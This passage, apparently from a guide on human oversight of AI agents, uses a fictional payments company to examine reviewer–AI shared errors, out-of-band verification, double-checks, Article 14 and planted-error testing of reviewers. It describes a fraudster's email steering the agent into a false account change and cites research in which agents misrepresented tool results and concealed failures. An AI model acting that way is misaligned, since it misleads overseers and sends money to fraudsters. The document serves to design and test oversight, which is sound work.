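The covariance measures how much the reviewer and the AI tend to fail on the same cases. It is zero if their failures are unrelated and positive if the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other.

Suppose 140 of the company's 160 payments are easy and 20 are hard. The agent gets one of the easy payments wrong and three of the hard ones. The clerk makes the wrong decision on 1% of the easy payments and 33% of the hard ones, so she is 95% accurate overall. If her errors were uncorrelated with the agent's, she would miss an average of 0.2 of its errors a week. She actually misses an average of 1.0, because three of the agent's four errors are on hard payments, where she is weak. She catches only 75% of the agent's errors, which you couldn't tell from her overall accuracy.

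If the colleague finds the same payments hard, the three rules perform as follows:

| Rule | Wrong payments sent, independent errors | Wrong payments sent, shared errors | Sound payments stopped, independent errors | Sound payments stopped, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.96 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Tie-break | 0.39 | 1.7 | 0.39 | 1.9 |
| Blocking | 0.20 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |

Performance worsens most under the tie-break rule, which now sends slightly more wrong payments than the advice rule. This is because the clerk's correct objections mostly concern hard payments, and the colleague wrongly overrules a third of those. Berger and colleagues' tie-breakers, who rejected only 47% of wrong AI answers, seem to have had the same difficulty.

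Rules for settling disagreements can't help when the person and the AI make the same error. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong in 23% of cases, and the first person disagreed with it in 13% of all cases. By subtraction, the two agreed on a wrong answer about 10% of the time.

Ghanem suggests measuring shared failure by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's errors by the reviewer's miss rate on errors from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. The clerk's ratio is 5, because she misses 25% of the agent's errors but would miss about 5% of errors spread evenly over all payments.

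Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. Two clerks from the same accounts office may also make similar mistakes on the same hard cases.

Using a second AI as the tie-breaker would save the colleague's time, but it is likely to make the same errors as the first. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a shared wrong answer often won the vote.

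Asking the same model again is even less useful. Li and Hai found that repeated answers from one model were nearly identical, and that taking the majority of three barely reduced the loss. Errors by models from different developers had an average correlation of about 0.6. By their formula, if each model is right 80% of the time and errors correlate at 0.6, a majority vote of infinitely many models would still be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model.

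A tie-breaker who draws on different evidence shares fewer errors with the reviewer and the AI. For the repair bill, the building manager, who saw the contractor come and go, is a better choice than a second clerk reading the same invoice. Fixed rules help for a similar reason. If a program compares the hours billed with the hours on the timesheet, a persuasive note can't affect the result. But the program finds only the kinds of fault it was written to find, as Ghanem points out about software checkers.

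### Giving the case to a person or the AI alone

The tie-break rule may do better than people who receive AI advice, but it did worse than the AI alone in all six datasets of *The hybrid confirmation tree*. This fits an earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). According to Berger and colleagues' summary, it found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone.

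*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. They estimated the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimates, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistically ideal combination of its estimates with theirs would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

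Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own about 18% closer to them but made the radiologists no more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when the AI was unsure. Radiologists who had been unsure improved, while those who had been confident that there was no abnormality got worse. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the right answers.

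Agarwal and colleagues describe how radiologists combined the two sources with an equation in log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

log-odds of final estimate = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × log-odds of own estimate

An ideal reader would exclude from the AI's evidence whatever he had already seen himself, then set both weights to 1. In the version that best fitted the radiologists' answers, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. They also treated its estimate as independent evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just read. The second mistake causes the harm, since giving good evidence too little weight would only have reduced the gains.

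For example, suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of an abnormality at 20%. The AI then gives a middling estimate, which on its own would double the odds. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow, and given that, the AI's estimate is slightly reassuring. It should multiply the odds by 0.8, lowering his probability to about 17%. The fitted weights instead raise it to 26%. The clerk makes a similar mistake if she takes "48 hours worked" in the agent's note as confirmation of the invoice, when the agent copied the number from the invoice.

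Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. They calculated the best assignment for one type of abnormality, using the AI's estimate to route each case. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should handle nearly everything. Even if it costs far more, radiologists should take part in only about 51% of cases, and they should read most of those without the AI. The most accurate assignment made fewer costly errors than radiologists reading every case unaided, and it saved about half of their time.

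The numbers apply to one image classifier from 2019, and "accurate" means agreeing with a panel of five specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for generative AI. With the AI's help, 48% of the radiologists did improve. Better training might raise that share, but the experiment didn't test this.

Splitting cases also means that nobody checks the ones the AI handles alone, which the law might not allow for high-risk systems. Under the tie-break rule, at least one person approves each decision.

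Assigning work by the agent's confidence would be dangerous at the payments company, because a fraudster's email can make the agent confident and wrong, whereas nobody was trying to deceive the AI in the X-ray study. The company should therefore keep the tiers it has set. The X-ray results suggest that, when reviewing a payment, the clerk may gain more from the building manager's timesheet, which the agent hasn't read, than from the agent's opinion of the invoice.

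## Verifying a high-risk action before it runs

The building manager's timesheet is useful to the clerk because the agent had no part in writing it. The company requires a source like this for each of the 40 high-risk payments a week, and the clerk has 12 minutes to check each payment against it.

### Confirming and verifying

*Confirming* an action means telling the system that it may go ahead. The clerk does this when she presses Approve or ticks a box labelled "I have checked the bank details". *Verifying* an action means comparing it with a source that the agent did not write and could not change. For example, she verifies a new account number by phoning the supplier on the number in the signed contract.

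A reviewer can easily confirm an action in the mistaken belief that they have verified it. For the packaging firm's €48,200, the proposed transfer, the supplier record and the agent's note all show the same account number. The agent filled in all three from the fraudster's email, so they are not independent sources. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents misrepresented what a tool had returned or concealed failures in their reports. A line such as "bank details validated" therefore doesn't show that any validation took place.

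### The procedure

Verification has six steps:

1. State the exact action, its target and its effect.
2. Get the key fact from a source outside the agent.
3. Type that fact into an empty field.
4. Preview the result.
5. Set a time limit, after which the action does not run.
6. Keep a way to undo the action.

A payment request that reads "Pay packaging invoice" is too vague for a clerk to check. If it reads "Send €48,200 to the account ending 4471, which replaced the account ending 0926 on Tuesday", the clerk can see what to ask about. The software should build this sentence from the transfer instruction that the bank will receive, not from the agent's description.

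The action's target also has to look different from similar targets. Hospitals used to give newborns temporary names such as Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Johnson. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one neonatal intensive care unit switched to names that included the mother's first name, such as Wendysgirl Jackson, and the odds of a near-miss order for the wrong baby fell by 36%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. Even so, if a company has two suppliers called Miller, showing the town next to each name would do no harm and could help reviewers tell them apart.

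The key fact to verify is the one that would do the most damage if it were wrong. For a changed bank account, that is the account number, and if an agent proposes deleting 3,214 customer records, it is whether anyone still needs them. AWS lists "out-of-band" approval, which uses a separate channel, among the options for financial transactions. It also advises giving reviewers the agent's reasoning and sources. These help a reviewer understand a bank account change, but the reviewer still has to get the account number from a source independent of the request.

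As in judgment-first review, the field starts empty and the agent's number stays hidden until the reviewer has filled it in. The software then compares the two numbers. Check digits, which are calculated from the rest of an account number, can expose a typing mistake, but they can't show that an account belongs to a fraudster, because its check digits are valid too.

A preview shows what an action will change. For the deletion, the software can run the search without deleting anything and list the records it finds. If the agent described them as inactive customers and the list includes one who ordered last week, the reviewer can refuse the deletion.

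If nobody completes the check in time, the action stays blocked. An approval should also expire, because a number the clerk verified on Thursday may have been changed on file by the following Wednesday.

A bank transfer is hard to reverse, so the company needs a chance to cancel it before the money leaves, for instance by holding high-risk payments until the next morning. Some companies might prefer to send one euro first as a test. A fraudster's account will also accept the euro, so the test helps only if the company calls the supplier on a known number and the supplier confirms that it arrived.

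### Re-entering a patient's identity

No trial has tested all six steps on an AI agent's actions, but a hospital trial compared clicking with typing. Doctors who order drugs and tests on a computer sometimes have the wrong patient's record open. To count these mistakes, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched for orders that a clinician placed, promptly withdrew and then placed for a different patient. Of the 223 such events they checked, 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. Using this method, they estimated that clinicians in four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. According to Columbia University, voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year for an average hospital.

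The researchers then randomly assigned clinicians to three groups and recorded 901,776 ordering sessions by 4,028 of them.

| Group | Before ordering, the clinician | Odds of a withdrawn and re-placed order, relative to no check (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Goes straight to the order screen | 1 |
| Confirmation | Sees the patient's name, gender and age, and clicks once | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
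| Re-entry | Types the patient's initials, gender and age | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) |

Clicking reduced the odds by 16% and typing by 40%. Columbia University and the Joint Commission (2023), which accredits American hospitals, both give 41% for typing, presumably from an unrounded ratio. The trial called the click an "ID-verify alert", although the alert only asked clinicians to confirm.

The measure counts only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves within minutes, so it misses wrong orders that nobody noticed. Safety researchers assume that both kinds of error have the same causes. If so, re-entry should reduce both, but the trial didn't show this directly.

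Re-entry also takes time. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* cites 6.6 seconds per session from Adelman's trial. Columbia University puts the error rate at 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. If every order had its own session, 100,000 orders would take 183 hours of typing and prevent about 23 errors, or one error for every eight hours. Clinicians would have caught many of those errors anyway. The actual typing time is lower because one session can include several orders. At the payments company, 6.6 seconds of typing for each of 40 high-risk payments would take less than five minutes a week.

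The benefit may not carry over to the fraudulent payment, though. A doctor with the wrong record open usually knows which patient she means, so she notices when the initials she types don't match the record. The clerk doesn't know the correct account number. If she types the number from the supplier record, it matches and the money goes to the fraudster. Re-entry from memory catches slips, where a person intends the right action but takes a different one. If the person has been deceived, the fact she types has to come from an outside source.

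Some slips can be prevented without an added step. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered more than 2.5 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph. This was not a randomized trial, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, report that the revised American guidance gives photographs its "strong" rating. Designers should try a clearer display first and have reviewers type only those facts that a display can't establish.

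### A block that worked too well

A *hard stop* prevents an action entirely, whereas an ordinary warning can be dismissed. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested something close to a hard stop for prescribing warfarin (a blood thinner) with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (an antibiotic), a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. According to Penn Medicine, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. A control group had the hospitals' usual procedure, which relied on pharmacists.

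The 1,981 clinicians set off 342 alerts. Clinicians in the blocked group did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) in the control group. By this measure, the block was about four times as effective.

After six months, the university's review board ended the trial because four patients in the blocked group had received a drug they needed late, the antibiotic in two cases and warfarin in the other two. None came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, although the researchers considered the delays clinically important. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving a control group without it would be unethical.

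The trial's measure could not have detected the problem because it counted every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug. Some patients, including some people with HIV, do need both drugs, and about 300 patients a year still received the combination at the two Penn hospitals. If clinicians in the blocked group had behaved like those in the control group, they would have abandoned about 26 orders instead of 111. The block therefore stopped about 85 additional orders, with one known delay for roughly every 21. Whether stopping those orders justified the delays depends on how many bleeds the block prevented, which neither percentage measures.

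Four patients are too few to estimate a reliable rate of harm, and the trial doesn't show that blocks are harmful in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But it mentions a rise in surgical infections after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive drug treatment around heart surgery. A company that blocks payments should therefore count the payments it delays as well as those it stops.

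### When a second check is not independent

Many companies require two signatures for a large payment, and many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine. A second check is *independent* if the second person works out the answer without learning the first person's answer. It is *primed* if the first person shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking, "This is 5 milligrams, can you sign?"

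There is little good evidence that two checks are better than one. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 hospital studies and rated three as good. One of these linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether staff did the checks. Across the studies, staff double-checked between 52% and 97% of doses. Only three of the 13 reported whether the checks were independent, so we can't learn from most of this research whether independent checks work.

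*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020) reports how often nurses' double-checks were independent or primed. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital's rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1.0%), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for 231 (6.5%). Double-checking was not significantly associated with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

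When double-checking was optional, nurses double-checked 26.3% of doses, and those doses had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may check better when they have a reason to, or the nurses who choose to double-check may be more careful anyway. The study wasn't randomized, so it can't separate these explanations.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organization, agrees that good studies are scarce but argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep independent checks and use them judiciously. That seems reasonable, because Westbrook and colleagues showed that primed checks do little but had only 36 independent checks, too few to test that kind well.

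Staff have understandable reasons for priming each other. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, a heavy workload, the lack of an available colleague and a belief that the check was unnecessary all made nurses less likely to double-check properly. A nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This is true for most doses, and a clerk would think the same way about an account that the company has paid for six years.

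If each of two clerks would miss one false account number in ten, two independent checks would miss one in a hundred. If the second clerk just accepts the first one's answer, they still miss one in ten and take twice as long. To make the second check independent, the company can give the second clerk a blank form and hide both the agent's number and the first clerk's. She should also use a different source, such as another person at the supplier whom she phones, and the first clerk shouldn't be her manager.

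### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds these into the system or identifies measures for the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system.

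The people who oversee the system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- "remain aware" of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The duty about automation bias is modest. A warning in the manual might make overseers aware of the bias, but doctors trained in AI still became less accurate when a language model gave them faulty suggestions. The general requirement of effective oversight is more demanding, although the article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

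Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on a camera feed with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these areas can have especially serious consequences.

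An explanatory recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the two people may belong to different organizations and that one of them may be the person operating the system. "Separately" suggests that each should reach a view alone, but the article doesn't prohibit the second person from seeing the first one's verdict. That verdict could influence the second person's check, as at the children's hospital, unless the deployer designs its forms to prevent this.

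None of these duties applies yet, because lawmakers postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

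Supplier payments are not among the high-risk areas that Legal 500 names, so the payments company probably has no duties under Article 14. It verifies because €48,200 is at stake.

### Twelve minutes on one payment

On Thursday, the packaging firm's payment reaches the clerk as a high-risk case.

| Minutes | What the clerk does | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Reads the exact action, with the new account number hidden | The account changed on Tuesday because of an email |
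| 2 to 4 | Opens the signed contract in an archive that the agent can't edit | The firm's phone number differs from the one in the email |
| 4 to 8 | Phones the firm and asks its bookkeeper to read out the account number | The firm hasn't changed banks |
| 8 to 9 | Types the number into the empty field | It doesn't match the proposal, and the software blocks the payment |
| 9 to 11 | Restores the old account and previews a corrected payment | The account is the one that received last month's payment |
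| 11 to 12 | Schedules the payment for the next morning, logs the call and reports the email | |

The check depends on where the clerk gets the phone number and how she asks about the account. She takes the phone number from the contract because the agent may have changed the one in the supplier record along with the account, in which case calling it would have reached the fraudster. She asks the bookkeeper to read out the account number because a busy bookkeeper might say yes to a primed question such as "Is your account the one ending 4471?"

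If the firm had changed banks, the account numbers would match and the payment could go out on Friday. A dishonest bookkeeper could still have read out his own account number, so a second clerk could phone someone else at the firm to check. If eight of the 40 high-risk payments each week involve a changed account and the second call takes five minutes, this adds 40 minutes a week. The company could make time for these calls, and keep its random checks of low-risk payments, by shortening the review of large payments to accounts that haven't changed in years.

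If nobody at the firm picks up, the payment stays blocked, and the clerk tries again the next day.

### How verification fails

Typing can become as automatic as clicking. If the software asks the clerk to type CONFIRM, she will soon do it out of habit. In the emergency department project, re-entering the patient's identity took 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system better. They may simply have learned the form, or they may have begun to copy the details from the top of the screen without thinking about the patient. The times don't show which. Asking for an account number that has just changed is safer than asking for a fixed word, because the clerk can't have learned it yet.

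If the approval screen hides the number but the agent shows it in a summary in another window or in a daily email of its proposals, the reviewer can copy it from there, and the log will record a perfect match. The form can ask whom she spoke to and what phone number she called, and the company's phone records would show whether she made the call. She could also call the phone number in the emailed request by mistake, so the software should compare the phone number she enters with the one in the contract.

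When two clerks check a payment, the first may work faster because a colleague will look at it later, and the second may sign without checking because the first is careful. If the first clerk then misses one error in five instead of one in ten, and the second only signs, the two do worse than one clerk working alone. Zhao and colleagues cite this spread of responsibility as a risk of double-checking, along with juniors' reluctance to question a senior colleague. Staff may skip most of a check even when they know they are in an exercise. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants carried out a median of one of the seven double-check items. Making each clerk responsible for a different fact might help, since nobody else will have checked it.

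Emergencies are harder to handle because some are real, but fraudsters invent others to rush people past the checks. If a supplier refuses to unload a truck until it is paid, a block that takes a day to clear could stop a factory. An emergency route should therefore bring in a person faster but require the same evidence. For example, an on-call manager could phone the supplier within 15 minutes, using the number in the contract. Penn's hospitals chose a similar arrangement for the two drugs. Ordering both prompts a call from a pharmacist, who can agree that the patient needs them.

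People who can't do their work within the rules will find ways around them. Weatherford and colleagues describe staff who scanned a copy of a patient's wristband away from the bedside, so the system recorded a check of a patient nobody had looked at. Some hospitals had allowed clinicians to open only one patient record at a time to prevent mix-ups, and clinicians responded by using colleagues' log-ins or giving orders by word of mouth. A randomized trial and several other studies then found that the limit didn't reduce wrong-patient errors, and the American guidance dropped it.

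At the payments company, the same thing would happen if the second clerk left her password on a note so that payments could go out while she was at lunch. Disciplining her would still leave the office without a second person at lunchtime. The company could name a deputy to cover for her, or hold high-risk payments until two o'clock, which would not delay them because they aren't released until the next morning.

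## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors

The payments company's log can show whether the clerk phoned a supplier, typed an account number or changed her first answer, but not how many wrong payments she approved. To measure this, the company needs payments that it already knows to be right or wrong.

Regulators face a similar problem. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists, which are simple but may not work, with experiments on overseers, which take a lot of resources. The payments company would pass most checklists because it has tiers, forms, time limits and a clerk with authority to refuse, but passing would not show whether she would catch the next wrong payment.

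### What a 95% approval rate leaves open

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels. The level determines how much police protection the woman gets.

Officers followed the VioGén system's recommendation in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites that figure, and the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) presents it as the audit's own finding. Since that study, the government has announced significant changes to the system, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025).

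Eticas may be right that officers are handing their decisions over to the software, but leaving 95% of ratings unchanged doesn't establish it. Suppose that at each of two police stations, 1,000 women report violence and the software rates 50 of them too low. Officers at each station raise 50 ratings and leave the other 95% unchanged. At the first station, they raise exactly the 50 that were too low. At the second, they choose 50 at random, and on average only 2.5 of those were too low.

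Eticas reports that officers can raise a rating but can't lower it. If this rule was already in place when Zurita Bayona collected the data, the 95% includes every case in which an officer thought the rating was too high but couldn't lower it.

Outcomes provide only limited evidence of whether reviewers catch errors. In 2022, VioGén rated the risk to Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes her case and also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall. Neither her death nor the overall reduction shows how carefully officers review the ratings. A high rating also brings protection, which may prevent an attack and make the rating look wrong afterwards. Researchers can't leave a comparison group of women unprotected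 to check whether high ratings were correct.

In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, Gemma Galdon, founder of Eticas, argues that without an audit, nobody knows whether protection reaches the right women. The payments company can test its reviewers more easily, because it can invent a wrong payment without putting anyone in danger.

### Planting errors in the queue

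A *planted error* is a known mistake that the company places among real recommendations to see whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The procedure for the payments company could look like this:

1. Copy a real mistake and change the supplier, dates and amounts.
2. Rate how hard it is to spot.
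3. Make sure that approving it can't move any money.
4. Tell reviewers that planted errors occur, but not when.
5. Insert it at a random time, in the same format as every other payment.
6. Reveal it as soon as the reviewer has decided.
7. Count it as caught only if the reviewer stopped the payment.

The first step matters because reviewers may find invented mistakes easier to catch than the agent's own. In the earlier example, the clerk missed 25% of the agent's errors but would have missed only 5% of errors spread evenly over all payments. If the company planted evenly spread errors, it would conclude that she catches 95% of errors, when she catches only 75% of the agent's. Ghanem also lists tests for mistakes in the requirements themselves, which get past any check against those requirements. For example, a bill for cleaning an office may match its purchase order even though the company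 moved out of that office in June.

The company should record how difficult each planted error is, because the mix of easy and hard errors can change the result. Suppose the clerk catches nine of ten easy errors and three of ten hard ones, or 60% overall. If the company plants 15 easy errors and five hard ones the next time, she will catch about 75% without having improved. The company should keep the mix constant or report results separately for each difficulty level.

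The company could use two safeguards to keep planted errors harmless. The payment software would discard any item on a hidden list, and the planted account number would belong to the company. If the software missed a planted item, the money would only move between the company's own accounts. The false details should appear on the clerk's screen but never in the real supplier record, where someone might forget to remove them. The company must also exclude planted errors from any data it uses to train or evaluate the agent.

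Tests involving high-risk payments need an extra precaution, because a good clerk will phone the supplier to check and alarm its bookkeeper about a fraud that never happened. The software could end the test when she enters the phone number from the signed contract, before she calls. This tests whether she gets the number from the right source, but not whether she would ask the supplier the right question.

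Employers should tell reviewers about planted errors, because secret tests would damage trust between the clerk and her employer and could also make her distrust the agent. Bainbridge opposed artificially raising a system's failure rate for the second reason. If the clerk believes the agent tried to pay for cleaning an empty office, she will think the agent is worse than it is. Telling her straight after her decision that the error was planted corrects that impression and stops her from spending an hour investigating it.

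The last step follows from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which describes error detection as depending on whether people can detect the error, whether the particular overseer can, and whether the available ways of intervening work. A clerk who notices the wrong amount and emails a question while the payment goes out has not prevented the error.

### Fake weapons in X-ray images

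Airports have long tested baggage screeners by planting fake threats. *Threat image projection* software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag at unpredictable intervals, and the screener learns immediately whether they caught it. EDPS recommends the method as a model for overseers of automated decisions, saying it keeps screeners attentive and gives them practice, but gives no detection rates to support this.

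A 2013 experiment by Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. They had 125 newly trained American airport screeners search simulated bags for threats. In the first blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the next block, half of the bags contained a threat, and screeners learned the right answer each time. The final block again had few threats. Screeners found a larger share of threats when threats were common. They also did better in the final block than in the first blocks, so the benefit of the practice seems to have carried over.

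Part of the improvement came from screeners becoming more willing to call something a threat. The screeners were new and taking their final assessment, and the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Still, it suggests that planted errors can improve detection as well as measure it, if reviewers see enough of them and get feedback. Two planted errors a week among 160 medium-risk payments would probably be too few to do this.

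The payments company could try a practice block on Monday mornings, with ten old payments, five of them wrong. At three minutes each, this would take half an hour, which is most of the company's spare time for the week, so it could instead run the block once a month.

A weapon projected into a luggage scan is visible in the image, so a screener who looks carefully has a fair chance of finding it. But the evidence against a payment may be in a timesheet that the clerk has to open, so a planted error also tests whether the clerk's screen leads her to the right document.

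### Twelve caught out of twenty

At two planted errors a week, the company has 20 results after ten weeks. Suppose the clerk caught 12 of the 20 errors, or 60%. The 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so she may be missing anywhere from about a fifth to about three-fifths of errors of this kind.

Twenty results are enough to rule out that she catches nearly everything, but too few to compare two clerks or two versions of a screen. If her colleague caught 16 of 20, the difference could easily be due to chance. After 200 planted errors with the same 60% catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%, but at two errors a week this would take almost two years.

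To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60% after introducing a new form of friction, the company would need about 97 planted errors before the change and 97 after it. At two a week, each period would take nearly a year. At five a week, each would take about 20 weeks, but planted errors would outnumber the four real ones, and the clerk might become more alert than in normal work. A larger firm with ten such clerks could plant two errors a week for each, pool the results and finish each period in five weeks. The pooled results would estimate the catch rate for the office as a whole, but would provide little information about any one clerk.

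A single miss is also too little evidence to act on. A clerk who catches 80% of planted errors has an 89% chance of missing at least one of the next ten, so a rule that requires retraining after one miss would soon send almost everyone, including good reviewers. If the company instead acts only when someone misses at least three of five planted errors, it would act on the 80% clerk about 6% of the time and on a clerk who catches only 40% about 68% of the time.

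### Better judgment or more reluctance?

Even a precise catch rate doesn't show how well a clerk can tell wrong payments from correct ones, because a clerk who refuses every payment catches every planted error. Langer and colleagues use signal detection theory to argue that whether a person reports an error depends on both discrimination (d′), the ability to tell errors from correct outputs, and response bias (c), the general tendency to report errors or not. They argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. At the payments company, a screen that shows billed hours next to timesheet hours should improve discrimination, while a manager who complains about late payments shifts the clerk's response bias towards accepting.

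*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, by Benk and Miller, gives the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. Most spreadsheets can calculate it.

Suppose the company adds a required question to its approval screen, and the clerk becomes more careful:

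| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (hit rate) | 95% (z = 1.645) | 90% (z = 1.282) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (false-alarm rate) | 60% (z = 0.253) | 40% (z = −0.253) |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| Response bias, c | −0.95 | −0.51 |

The clerk's acceptance of wrong recommendations fell from 60% to 40% mostly because she became more reluctant to accept anything, which is a change in c. Her ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, d′, barely rose. If d′ had stayed the same and she had only grown reluctant enough to accept 40% of wrong recommendations, she would have accepted 87% of right ones. She accepted 90%, so better judgment accounts for three percentage points.

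The company may still want the clerk to be more reluctant. Each week, among 160 medium-risk payments, of which four are wrong, she now stops 0.8 more wrong payments and delays 7.8 more correct ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong payment costs more than about ten delays. But the company might get the same effect without the question by telling her to hold any payment she doubts.

The uncertainty in the catch rate carries over into these calculations. With 20 planted errors, of which the clerk accepted eight, d′ could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.1, even if the company knows the hit rate exactly, so a rise of 0.14 is far too small to detect. The formulas also assume that right and wrong recommendations produce bell curves of equal width in the reviewer's mind. If the widths differ, that alone can produce small changes in d′. If the clerk catches every planted error, z has no finite value.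 The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of accepted errors and one to the total, so that zero accepted out of ten becomes 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%.

Readers who compare studies should check what each one counts as a hit. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines language models that oversee other AI systems, a hit is the rejection of an error, and a negative c means a tendency to reject. By that convention, the clerk's d′ before the change is still 1.39, but her c is +0.95 instead of −0.95.

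Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair recommendations, which first requires a standard of fairness to determine which recommendations the reviewer should have stopped. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with help from AI. They were no more likely to follow a fair system than an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Some may have noticed the unfairness and let it pass, in which case training them to spot it would not help.

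### What review time, overrides and requests for evidence can show

Planted errors produce results slowly, but an approval log provides new data every day. Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring the log for three signs that review is getting weaker. All three still need testing on people who oversee AI agents.

| Sign | What weak review might look like | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
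| Review time | It falls while approvals hold steady, or doesn't rise for complex cases | The clerk has become faster, or the screen is clearer |
| Overrides | The clerk disagrees with the agent less often over time, or less often on complex cases | The agent has improved, or managers discourage overrides |
| Requests for evidence | The clerk opens no more documents for large payments than for small ones | The first screen already shows what she needs |

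Review time is most useful at the extremes. Nobody can read an invoice, an order and a timesheet in four seconds, so approving a payment that requires all three in that time suggests the clerk didn't check them properly, even if the payment was correct. A three-minute approval shows much less, because the clerk may have been answering an email.

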